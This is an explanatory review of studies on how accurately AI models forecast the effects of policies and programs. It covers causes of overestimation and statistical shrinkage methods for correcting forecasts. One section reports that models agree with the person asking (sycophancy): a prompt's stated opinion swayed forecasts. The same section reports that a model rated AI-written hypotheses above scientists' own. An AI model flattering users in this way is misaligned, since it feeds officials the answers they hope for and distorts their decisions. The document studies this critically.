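In other tests, models predict only whether an outcome rises or falls. Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about policies from 11 countries. The models answered 98.7% of yes/no questions about these findings correctly. When they had to choose among an increase, a decrease and no significant change, their accuracy fell to 69.3%.

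The two formats used different cases, 14 for the yes/no questions and 26 for the three-option questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a third option. The correct answer was also "no" in at least 13 of the 14 yes/no cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored at least 93%.

The three-option scores ranged from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for GPT-5.2. When the outcome had increased, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease. Taking the most common of ten answers barely helped, because a model usually repeated the same mistake.

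One of the most cited studies in behavioral economics found that parents picked up their children later after a daycare center began to fine them for lateness. The models predicted this result correctly only 39% of the time. The findings in the test were deliberately well-known ones that the models had probably seen in training, so the scores measure how well the models recall and apply published results, not how well they forecast new ones.

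Prompts mattered much more here than in Vivalt's test. On the three-option questions, accuracy was 72% with a plain question and 93% when the model had to reason step by step. It fell to 34%, about the same as guessing, when the prompt added a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. Vivalt's alternative prompts suggested ways of thinking but not an answer. If an official mentions in a prompt what colleagues expect, the model may just repeat the colleagues' view.

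An earlier test was larger but had similar limits. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, a GPT model chose among the true version, its opposite and a version with no relationship, and it was right 78% of the time. It answered almost perfectly on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrongly on 18%. It had particular difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

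Chen and colleagues removed numerical effects from the conclusions because they thought effect sizes were too hard to predict at the time. A year later, Vivalt's models were forecasting effect sizes with useful accuracy. Getting the direction of effects right doesn't show whether forecasts are too high, since a model that predicts twice the true size of every effect still gets every direction right.

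### No scored forecasts of sweeping reforms

No published study appears to have compared AI forecasts of a large-scale reform's benefits with what the reform achieved. Several closely related projects measure something else.

In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict pension enrollment among China's flexible workers, who don't have standard jobs. Enrollment matters to the success of a pension reform, but it doesn't measure how much better off people are in old age, or what they gave up to pay their contributions.

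*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) covers a much wider range of policies, with a dataset of 1,260 policies on AI. Models predict which groups each policy will affect and whether it will help or harm them. The correct answers come from experts' written analyses, not from measured effects, so a model could score well while repeating any overestimates of benefits in those analyses. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasters overestimate effects on average.

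Forecasts that depend on political events are harder to check. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis asked models to predict economic and policy outcomes under different election results, and knew of no study that had tested the accuracy of such forecasts. Only one candidate takes office, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other. Agreement between models doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, because the models may share the same mistake.

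Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without an intervention. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes that affected crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. A statistical model uses data from before each change to estimate what activity would have been without it. AI models and 12 people then predict whether actual activity was more than 20% above that estimate, more than 20% below it or in between. The same design could test forecasts of a national reform, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the months pass and other things change. The paper's longest outcome window ended after 90 days, while the benefits of children's health insurance took decades to appear.

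Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, offer a better benchmark for forecasts about job training. They used tax records covering all American adults to predict what trainees would have earned without the program, and compared the resulting effect estimates with those from 37 randomized trials. The errors were about as small as those of the trials. The estimates are made after the fact, but they could be used to score forecasts for the many training programs that never had a trial. The method relies on data from people outside the program, so it would be much less useful for a reform that changed everyone's wages at once.

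Even with good measurements, evidence about a model's calibration on sweeping reforms would accumulate slowly. Suppose a model gave 80% intervals for ten reforms, but its intervals captured the result only 60% of the time. It would have about a 63% chance of capturing six or more of the ten results, and a perfectly calibrated model could also capture only six by chance. Reforms in different countries could provide more cases, but researchers would have to record the forecasts first and then wait years for the results.

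## Possible causes of AI overestimates

When GPT-4 simulated participants in survey experiments, it overestimated the effects by a factor of about 1.8, but the direct forecasts of the best 2026 models were fairly well calibrated. At least six things could push an AI forecast too high. Some would make every effect look too large, including harms, while others would make all programs look better than they are.

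### Training text full of successes

Language models learn about programs from text, and journals prefer to publish striking results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publish before anyone knows the results. A model trained mostly on ordinary papers could learn to expect nearly every intervention to work.

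*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) roughly estimates how much the psychology literature overstates its success rate. If papers present 92% of their findings as successes and only 36% replicate, the overstatement is 56 percentage points, or less if some failed replications missed real effects. The training text also contains people's own predictions, which are about twice as high as they should be, so a model could learn the same optimism from them.

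Lee proposed a direct test in April 2026. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show models only what was known when each trial began, and compare the models' estimated chances of success with the outcomes. Lee expects the estimates to be too high for trials that failed, but reports no results.

The closest test since then found underestimates instead. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to be completed. Their average answers ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. This is only weak evidence against Lee's hypothesis, because a trial can be completed and show that the drug doesn't work. Lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset. The models also recognized many of the trials and wrongly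 recalled some completed ones as stopped, which may have lowered their forecasts.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the hypothesis. In the study, 26 models proposed hypotheses for research puzzles taken from scientists' recent papers. The scientists had predicted the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the scientists had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Models without the extra training that turns them into helpful chatbots were not consistently better, which points to the text they learned from rather than a habit of pleasing users. But a model that seldom proposes "no effect" as a hypothesis may still forecast small effects when asked for a number.

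The models in Vivalt's test learned from much the same literature and exaggerated only mildly, so biased training text doesn't always lead to large overestimates. But those models had no web search, which Chauhan argues can add further bias because papers with null results are harder to find and summaries tend to leave out caveats. Chauhan calculates that such biases could more than double the original distortion, but the calculation multiplies assumed values that nobody has measured in a working system.

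Lee also suggests adding records of failed trials to the prompt. That might well make forecasts more accurate, but it wouldn't show why they had been too high, because it would lower them whatever the cause. Another of Lee's suggestions, checking whether models make larger errors in fields with more publication bias, is more informative.

### Simulated people who read every word

Suppose a city emails its residents about a savings program. If 40% of them open the email, half of those read it, and reading it raises enrollment by 5 percentage points, the effect of sending the email is

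0.40 × 0.50 × 5 = 1 percentage point

A simulation puts the email into every prompt, so every simulated resident "reads" it. The forecast will be 5 points even if the model predicts readers' behavior perfectly.

Participants in survey experiments have the text in front of them, so unopened emails can't explain GPT-4's errors there, but people may skim the text or give it little weight. The best evidence on this comes from *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026). In that study, OpenAI's o3-mini toned down ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, by replacing emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism." Then 176 American conservatives rated the headlines, seeing either the original or the edited version of each. The model also simulated each participant, using their age, gender, race and attitudes.

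| Effect of the milder words (scale points) | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Openness to the writer's view (1 to 7) | 0.04 | 0.29 |

None of the effects on real readers was statistically significant, while all four simulated effects were. Five other OpenAI models also predicted significant effects on every outcome.

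Real readers' trust in a headline was 0.87 points higher for each standard deviation of familiarity with the topic. For simulated readers, the difference was 0.03 points, even though the prompt included each person's familiarity with each headline.

Feroz and Kunst also showed both versions side by side to another 100 conservatives, who rated the edited headlines 3.7 points less biased on a 100-point scale. As a share of each scale's range, the milder words reduced perceived bias by 1.5% among people who saw one version, 3.7% among people who compared the two, and 7.3% among simulated readers. The scales and samples differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, close attention to wording seems to explain only part of the gap, since the simulated readers reacted about twice as strongly as people who compared the versions.

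In a second experiment, o3-mini could rewrite whole headlines in a style closer to conservatives' own. This time the edits raised real conservatives' trust by 0.37 points, compared with 0.54 in the simulation, and their sense that the headline told the whole story by 0.15, compared with 0.50. The simulation correctly predicted that the rewriting would help but overestimated how much. Three of the other models erred in the opposite direction, predicting that liberals would react badly, but real liberals did not.

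The vaccination trials fit the same pattern. Batistoni and colleagues trained models on related studies, and the wording affected most of these models far more than it affected real people.

Researchers could test whether inattention causes the overestimate by sending a message to one group and having another group read the same message aloud. If inattention is the cause, the simulated effect should be nearly right for the group that read it aloud and too high for the other. If it is too high for both, the model overestimates how much the message persuades people.

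### Answers that vary too little

A simulation can predict an effect correctly in points but overestimate it in standard deviations (SDs) if the simulated participants' answers vary less than real people's. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If real people's answers have an SD of 20 points, the effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 SD. If the simulated answers have an SD of 10 points, the same effect is 0.20 SD. Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem, because their SD shrinks when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

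This cause is the easiest to check, because the overestimate should disappear when researchers compare effects in their original units. It remains in the news experiment, where all effects are in scale points, and GPT-4 also exaggerated survey effects measured in percentage points. Low variation would also inflate every effect on a given outcome by the same factor, whereas Li and Ji found that models' errors differed widely between interventions.

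The simulated readers' answers seem to have varied less than those of real readers. With the same number of people and headlines, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on trust was 0.09 points wide for simulated readers and 0.24 for real ones. If Feroz and Kunst had divided each effect by the spread of its own group's answers, the simulation's overestimate would probably have been even larger.

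When simulated people vary too little, dividing a simulated effect by their standard deviation inflates it. Researchers can avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation among real people, which they often know from earlier surveys. Low variation can't have inflated the direct forecasts in Vivalt's test, because Vivalt converted each forecast with the same standard deviation as its result.

### General optimism

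A model might also expect things to turn out well in general. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this in 16 models with 60 invented scenarios, ten of them about public policies such as congestion pricing or a longer school day. For each scenario, a model estimates the probability of success and, in a separate prompt, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama then calculate

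skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

and call a positive skew optimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models are optimistic, with skews from 4 to 17 points. The exceptions are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−8).

Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after post-training, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family, including from −3 to 12 in the largest Llama model. Developers' choices can evidently change how a model answers questions about probability.

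But the skew is a poor measure of optimism. It equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that puts success at 60% and failure at 50% has a skew of 10, and so does a model with those estimates reversed. A model that gave every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would have a skew of zero, however many of the projects failed. A positive skew means that a model gives high probabilities to whichever outcome it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama recognize this for GPT-5.4-mini, which overrates both outcomes, but still classify the model as optimistic.

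They published the average answers of six models from a smaller set of runs, which allow a better comparison. The last column below averages the stated probability of success with the probability implied by the answer about failure.

| Model | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Skew | Combined estimate of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57 | 56 | +13 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 56 | +10 | 49 |
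| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 56 | +6 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54 | 51 | +5 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48 | 56 | +4 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 49 | −8 | 47 |

Sonnet's combined estimate is about as optimistic as those of Haiku and Gemini Pro, although Sonnet is classed as a pessimist and the other two as optimists. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can check whether any of these estimates is too high. The questions also cover only whether a policy will succeed, not how large its effect will be.

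A test of optimism needs programs with known results, including some that did harm. An optimistic model would overestimate the benefits of good programs and underestimate the damage from bad ones, while a model that merely exaggerates would overestimate both. The Ghanaian vaccination trial is a small piece of evidence against general optimism, since three of the five models predicted that offering people money would make them less likely to get vaccinated.

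### Extrapolating growth

An AI may overestimate a program's benefits by assuming that its early growth will continue. Suppose a tutoring program doubles every year, growing from 1,000 students to 8,000 in three years. A forecast of four more doublings would put its reach at 128,000. If only 20,000 students are eligible, that forecast is more than six times too high, and so is the forecast of total benefit, even if the estimated effect per student is right.

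Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models are more prone to this kind of error. They simulated epidemics in which cases rise exponentially until public health measures bring them down. They gave each model 60 steps of the rise as unlabeled numbers and had it forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast consisted of five values, from a low one (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th).

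More capable models tended to make worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. These models detected the exponential growth and raised the upper end of their forecasts to follow it, but left the lower end where it was. When cases fell, the upper end was far too high.

Merrill and colleagues then repeated the test with numbers that rose in a straight line before a similar fall. More capable models did better on this version (a correlation of 0.61), so the failure requires both accelerating growth and a later reversal.

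The same thing happened with real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation, though Merrill and colleagues had picked these because the trend broke. Their measles data provide a fairer test because they include every suitable outbreak season in the American states from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in all. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

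Context about what the numbers represented helped in some cases. The problem disappeared for COVID-19 when the prompt named the country and the starting date, but it persisted for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

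Extrapolating growth can't account for GPT-4's exaggeration, because most trials measure an effect at a fixed date and so provide no growth curve to extrapolate. In Vivalt's test, more capable models tended to be more accurate. Extrapolation is a greater risk for sweeping reforms whose benefits are supposed to spread or compound for decades. If it causes an overestimate there, the error should grow with the time horizon and be largest at the upper end of the range.

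### Agreeing with the person who asks

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An official who asks how much "our new tutoring program" will help is hinting at the answer they want.

Researchers could test whether framing affects a model's forecasts by giving it the same program and evidence in messages from a supporter, an opponent and somebody with no stake in the program. The true effect is the same each time, so any difference between the forecasts must come from the framing. They could test for political slant by attributing the same policy to different parties. If the forecasts were equally high in every version, something else would be causing the overestimates.

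Cho and Koshiyama ran a loosely similar test. Whether they described a scenario as happening to "a person," to "you" or to "your friend" changed the skew of two models by less than two points. Their conclusion that sycophancy doesn't explain the skew goes too far, because none of the versions states what the user believes or would like to hear. Adding a single sentence of good or bad news about the scenario had a much larger effect, with a gap between the good-news and bad-news versions of 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Sonnet 4.6. Some of that change was justified, since the added sentences gave relevant facts, such as whether a company's founder had any experience.

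Stated opinions can sway a model. In Yanjie He's test, the false claim about analysts' views pushed the model toward expecting no effect. A model's tendency to agree with users therefore inflates forecasts only if the people who ask about a program tend to favor it, which is likely when they designed it or have to defend its budget.

Models may also overrate their own work. In the news experiment, o3-mini overestimated the effect of edits it had written, but so did the five models that hadn't written them, so the result can be explained without a preference for its own edits. Models may still favor AI writing in general. When Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the novelty of hypotheses on a nine-point scale, it gave those written by AI an average of 6.7 and the scientists' own 4.4. The scientists' ratings didn't support this preference. An AI forecast therefore shouldn't be the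 only basis for judging a program that an AI designed.

### Which causes have the best evidence

Several causes can act at once. If a simulation overstates an effect in points by 50%, and the standard deviation (SD) of its answers is half that of real answers, the forecast in SD units will be three times the true effect (1.5 × 2). The causes below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they inflate forecasts of an intervention's effects.

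1. Simulated participants react too strongly to what they read. Feroz and Kunst compared real and simulated readers of the same headlines, and six models made the same mistake. How much of it is due to inattention remains unclear.
2. Models extrapolate growth too far. The experiment is the most convincing of all, because it has a matched control and the result holds in real data, but it concerns epidemics and prices, not social programs.
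3. Simulated answers vary too little. The arithmetic is certain, but it can't explain the main overestimates, which researchers measured in points.
4. Models agree with the person who asks. Stated opinions clearly influence their answers, but the evidence here doesn't show that a user's hopes raise a forecast of a program's effect.
5. Training text over-represents successes. The bias in the literature is well documented. Its influence on forecasts is not, and the well-calibrated results of 2026 suggest that models can largely overcome it.
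6. Models are optimistic in general. The main evidence comes from a measure that can't distinguish optimism from a tendency to give high numbers.

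## Correcting a forecast with the trial record

An official can correct an inflated forecast without knowing what inflated it. The official needs only the results of similar past programs and the errors in the forecaster's earlier predictions. Shrinkage moves the forecast toward the average result of those programs, and moves it further if the forecaster has been less accurate.

1. Define the outcome, its unit, the people it covers, the follow-up date and what the comparison group receives.
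2. Choose a reference class of past programs that includes the failures.
3. Estimate the average true effect in that class (m) and the spread of its true effects (s).
4. Estimate the forecaster's typical error (e) from past forecasts with known results.
5. Combine the new forecast (f) with the class average.
6. Adjust for what the program will lose or gain at full scale.
7. Convert the effect into benefits and compare them with the costs.

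The spread in step 3 must leave out chance error in the trials, because including it would give the forecast too much weight. For the large British and American education trials, that means using 0.09 SD instead of 0.12.

### How much weight the forecast deserves

The simplest model of a forecast is the true effect plus an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the size of the effect. The corrected forecast lies somewhere between the class average and the original forecast:

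corrected forecast = m + w × (f − m)

A weight (w) of 0 ignores the forecast and a weight of 1 accepts it unchanged. The corrected forecast misses a share 1 − w of whatever makes this program different from the average one, and it takes in a share w of the forecaster's error. Its expected squared error is therefore

(1 − w)² × s² + w² × e²

A higher weight reduces the part that depends on s and increases the part that depends on e. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at (1 − w) × s² = w × e², which gives

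w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

At this weight the expected squared error is s²e² ÷ (s² + e²). That is smaller than both s² and e², so the combination is more accurate than either the class average or the forecast alone.

The formula weights each number by the inverse of its squared error. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) uses weights of this kind, among others, to combine a forecast for one person or firm with the average for all of them. The paper also tests weights that limit how badly a user can do, which may suit someone who knows s and e only roughly.

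### A worked example

An AI model forecasts that a tutoring program will raise test scores by 0.30 SD. Suppose that past programs average 0.06 SD, their true effects have a spread of 0.10, and the model's typical error is 0.15. Then

w = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.31

corrected forecast = 0.06 + 0.31 × (0.30 − 0.06) ≈ 0.134 SD

The remaining uncertainty is the square root of the expected squared error, or 0.083 SD. If effects and errors follow bell curves, the 80% interval extends 1.28 times that far on each side of the corrected forecast, from 0.03 to 0.24 SD. The model's original forecast is above this range.

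With these numbers, the model's forecasts alone are less accurate (squared error of 0.0225) than predicting 0.06 SD for every program (0.0100). They are still useful, because combining them with the 0.06 SD prediction reduces the error to 0.0069.

The official can then compare the effect with the cost. If tutoring costs $1,200 per student and the official values a gain of one SD at $12,000, the program is worth its cost if its effect exceeds 0.10 SD. The chance of that is about 66%, and the expected net benefit is about $400 per student.

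That calculation assumes the national program works as well as the trials. If it achieves only 60% of the trial effect, the corrected forecast falls to 0.080 SD, with an 80% interval from 0.02 to 0.14. The chance that the program pays off drops to about 35%, and the expected loss is about $240 per student. Uncertainty about the 60% matters much less than the reduction itself. If the share could easily be 40% or 80%, the spread around the forecast grows from 0.05 to 0.06 SD, and the chance that the program pays off barely changes.

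The right adjustment for scale depends on the reference class. An average from small trials run by a program's designers probably needs a large reduction. An average from large trials under ordinary management already includes some of the losses from scaling up, so taking off another 40% would count those losses twice.

### Measuring the forecaster's error

The error should come from the same model, answering the same kind of question with the same prompt. It is the square root of the average squared error, adjusted to leave out chance error in the trials. For studies released since May 2026, it is about 0.12 SD for GPT-6 Astra and 0.16 SD for GPT-5.1, based on Vivalt's figures. The example's 0.15 is in that range, but few of those studies tested large programs. If past forecasts were too high on average, the user should subtract the average excess from the new forecast before shrinking it.

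Asking the model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for a record of results. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusts AI probability forecasts with James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions. It measures the noise by how much the model's answers vary over ten runs. Shrinkage can remove random variation, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

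Repeating a question barely changes Astra's forecasts of treatment effects, which implies a random error of only about 0.01 SD, far below its typical error of 0.12 SD. Someone who used 0.01 as the typical error would give the forecast a weight of 0.99 and leave it almost unchanged.

### Combining several forecasters

People's forecasts need the same correction. DellaVigna and Vivalt use the record of the Social Science Prediction Platform to build "optimal forecasts" by shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate predictions. The platform advises researchers to average the forecasts of even a small crowd, shrink the average toward realistic benchmarks and weight people by past accuracy.

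If two forecasters make independent errors, and one is typically off by 0.10 SD and the other by 0.20 SD, the first should get four times the weight of the second. Two AI models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, so a second model improves the forecast less than this rule implies.

DellaVigna and Vivalt also use the corrected forecasts to plan trials, because an inflated forecast leads to a trial that is too small. Halving the expected effect from 0.20 to 0.10 SD raises the number of participants needed for 80% power from about 800 to about 3,100.

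### A wider reference class for a sweeping reform

Now suppose the forecast of 0.30 SD is for a reform of the whole school system. The official doubts that ordinary programs are a good guide and chooses a much wider class, with an average of zero and a spread of 0.30 SD. The table compares the results.

| Assumptions | Weight on the forecast | Corrected forecast (SD) | 80% interval (SD) | Chance of more than 0.10 SD |
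|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, forecast error 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 66% |
| Sweeping reform, forecast error 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.41 | 85% |
| Sweeping reform, forecast error 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.11 | −0.20 to 0.42 | 51% |

Widening the class while keeping the same forecast error means that the less the official knows about such reforms, the more weight the formula gives the AI model's forecast. That would be right if the model predicted the benefits of sweeping reforms as accurately as those of ordinary programs, but nobody has a record that shows this.

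A larger forecast error seems more realistic. With an error of 0.40 SD, the corrected forecast is close to the one for an ordinary program, but the interval is about three times as wide. The chance that the reform does harm is 33%, compared with 5% for the ordinary program. Since 0.40 is a guess, an official should see the results for several assumed errors before relying on any of them.

### Multipliers, slopes and mixtures

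The simplest correction is to multiply every forecast by the same number. This factor was 0.56 for GPT-4's simulated participants and is about one half for human forecasters. But a factor derived from one set of forecasts may not suit another. In the three nudge studies that Bowen rescored, the scientists' average forecast would have to be multiplied by 0.47 for flu vaccinations, 0.32 for the nudge units and 0.07 for gym visits to match the average result.

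Gelman and colleagues derive a multiplier from the way effects differ between people. They start with a plausible effect for someone on whom the treatment works as intended. Effects on the people it reaches might then range from zero to that figure, with an average of half. The treatment does nothing for everyone else, such as patients who don't take a pill or students who don't pay attention. As a default, Gelman and colleagues suggest that this group makes up 50% of people for direct interventions and 90% in marketing, which most people ignore. The rule is

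average effect ≈ (1 − share unaffected) × ½ × plausible effect

The correction is to divide the plausible effect by 4 for a direct intervention and by 20 for marketing. If tutoring raises scores by 0.40 SD when it works as intended, a reasonable first guess for its average effect is 0.10 SD.

One of their examples is how knowing someone in a social group, such as a recently unemployed person, changes political attitudes on a five-point scale. Perhaps a third of people are open to changing their minds. Of these, 40% might move one point in favor, 10% one point against, and the rest not at all. The average effect is then (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.1 points, although most of those who changed their minds moved a full point in favor. Gelman and a coauthor had estimated effects for 14 such issues, mostly between 0.05 and 0.1 points.

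The same reasoning can show that a published effect is implausible. A trial of an early childhood program reported that it raised adult earnings by 42%. Many of the children presumably gained almost nothing, so the program would have had to at least double the earnings of others to produce that average. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the estimate is probably far too high.

Three researchers who were planning studies tried a version of the method. All three liked it, though one researcher's estimate didn't change and they found it hard to describe the people in the middle of the range. These interviews did not test whether the method makes forecasts more accurate. The rule applies only to a guess about what happens when a treatment works. If an AI model's forecast already averages in students who skip their tutoring, dividing it by four would be a mistake.

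The user can correct a new forecast by applying the line fitted to the forecaster's past forecasts and their results. When forecasts are true effects plus unrelated errors, the calibration slope estimates w, so the user doesn't need to estimate s and e separately. The line also works for a model that doubles every effect, even though such a model breaks the assumption behind the weight formula.

However, estimating the slope precisely requires many past results. With the values in the worked example and trials that have a standard error of 0.08 SD, the 95% interval for the slope would run from 0.03 to 0.59 with 20 past forecasts. With 100, it would still run from 0.18 to 0.43.

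A mixture allows for many programs having no effect. Suppose 60% of programs have no effect, and the other 40% have an average effect of 0.15 SD with a spread of about 0.11 SD. The overall average and spread are the same as before, 0.06 and 0.10 SD. A forecast of 0.30 SD is about four times as likely for a program that has an effect as for one that has none, so it raises the chance of an effect from 40% to 74%. The best estimate of the effect, if there is one, is 0.20 SD, so the corrected forecast is 0.74 × 0.20 ≈ 0.15 SD.

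| Original forecast (SD) | Halved | Shrunk toward the average (w = 0.31) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The mixture keeps more of a very high forecast, because a useless program would rarely receive one. This suits fields such as nudges, where most effects are tiny and a few are large. Halving the forecast gives nearly the same answers for forecasts of 0.10 SD or more, but only because of the numbers in this example. Halving also leaves a forecast of zero unchanged, but if programs of that class average 0.06 SD, a noisy forecast of zero is probably a little too low.

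### Correcting twice

A good AI model may already know that most programs have small effects and allow for it. Suppose the model in the worked example considered 0.30 SD, corrected it to 0.134 and reported only the corrected figure. An official who doesn't know this and shrinks it again gets

0.06 + 0.31 × (0.134 − 0.06) ≈ 0.083 SD

The result is below the 0.10 SD needed to cover the cost, so the official rejects a program with a 66% chance of paying off. An official who made this mistake with every proposal would reject many of the best programs, because those are furthest above the average.

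Vivalt's results suggest that the risk is real. When every question counts equally, Astra's squared error after removing chance error is 0.0092, compared with 0.0211 for predicting the other papers' average. Treating these as e² and s² gives a weight of 0.0211 ÷ (0.0211 + 0.0092) ≈ 0.70. But Astra's slope is 0.86, so its forecasts needed less shrinkage than the formula implies, as we would expect if the model had already shrunk them somewhat.

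With a class average of 0.06 SD, a slope of 0.86 shrinks a forecast of 0.30 SD to 0.27, while the weight of 0.31 in the worked example shrinks it to 0.13. That difference could decide whether a program gets funded. The case for light shrinkage is weaker if Vivalt fitted the line in the other direction, which would put the calibration slope near 0.7, or if the model forecasts large social programs less accurately than the studies in the sample.

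Before any results are in, an official can look for signs that the model's forecasts have already been shrunk by asking it about many programs and measuring how much the forecasts vary. In the worked example, true effects have a spread of 0.10 SD. Unshrunk forecasts would have a spread of √(0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18 SD, and correctly shrunk ones about 0.055 SD. Forecasts almost certainly need shrinking if they vary more than true effects. They may not if they vary less, though a small spread can also come from cautious answers that barely distinguish programs that work from those that don't.

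### When a pilot is cheap

At full scale, the tutoring program in the example has an expected effect of 0.080 SD, too small to cover its cost. If the only options are to launch it nationally or drop it, the official should drop it. A pilot changes the decision because the official can then launch the program only if the pilot goes well.

A pilot that randomly assigns 4,000 students individually, under the same management as the full program, would have a standard error of about 0.032 SD. Updating on its result would have roughly a 32% chance of raising the forecast above 0.10 SD. Averaged over all possible results, including those that lead the official to drop the program, the option to launch is worth about $105 per student, or more than $10 million for a program that would reach 100,000 students. Tutoring half of the pilot's students would cost $2.4 million, plus the cost of the evaluation.

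Almost all of this value comes from the chance that the program is much better than expected. If the official were nearly certain that the effect was 0.080 SD, the same pilot would be worth almost nothing. Heavy shrinkage does the most harm to decisions about whether to run a pilot, because it can rule out the large effects that make one worthwhile.

Choosing what to test by the upper end of a forecast would change many decisions. For the six models in Vivalt's study, ranking questions by the 90th percentile of the forecast instead of its mean replaced 21% to 40% of the top tenth. But the forecast ranges include chance error in each study's result, so a high upper end can also mean that the planned study is small.

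### Recalibrating simulations with human data

Researchers who simulate participants can correct the results with answers from a small number of real people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three experiments about foreign-policy decisions. One measured whether people take more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals or as a leader with advisers, and GPT-4o simulated each participant. In the group settings, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons.

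To correct the size of an effect, Zhu and colleagues compared humans and simulations on a subset of participants and applied the difference to the whole simulation. For example, the simulated effect might be 12 points overall and 10 points in the subset, while the real effect in the subset is 4 points. The simulation is 6 points too high in the subset, so the corrected overall estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 points.

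With a quarter of the human results, this correction halved the typical error for people who decided alone, from 0.224 to 0.112. With three quarters, the error fell to 0.038, though partly because the benchmark included the same people's answers.

The human data alone did almost as well. In a separate comparison using a quarter of the human results, the average error was 0.086 without the simulation and 0.100 with the full correction. A version that gave the simulation only as much weight as the data supported, typically 0.11 to 0.12, had an error of 0.085. In the example above, a weight of 0.12 would move the human estimate from 4 points to 4 + 0.12 × (12 − 10) ≈ 4.2.

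Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulations would be more useful when the human sample is unrepresentative, since a model can simulate people missing from the sample. They drew 120,000 samples that overrepresented certain groups. The simulation moved the estimate in the right direction 54% of the time but reduced the error only 41% of the time, because it often overshot. Average error rose for every task and sample size.

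These results fit the view of Hullman and colleagues, who prefer statistical correction to treating simulated people as real ones but warn that the gains may be modest when behavior varies a lot. Here, almost all the improvement came from asking real people.

Calibration looks better in tests on synthetic data. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses synthetic data with a true effect of 0.30. The raw simulated effect averages 0.75, and a correction fitted to human answers recovers the true effect almost exactly. However, the data were designed to meet the method's assumptions, and real simulations may not meet them.

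*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a rule that researchers should not use a simulation if its estimated bias is as large as the smallest effect they care about, because adding more simulated people does not reduce the bias. Even if the bias is only half that effect, the simulation needs four times as many participants as a human study. In the experiment with milder news headlines, the simulated effect on trust was 0.22 points too high, so this rule would exclude that model from any study looking for a smaller effect.

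### AI predictions and small trials

A corrected forecast can also make a small trial more informative. Suppose a trial of 400 students finds that tutoring raises scores by 0.05 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. The corrected forecast before the trial was 0.134 SD, with an uncertainty of 0.083. The same weight formula, with 0.083 as the spread and 0.10 as the error, gives the trial a weight of 0.41:

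0.134 + 0.41 × (0.05 − 0.134) ≈ 0.10 SD

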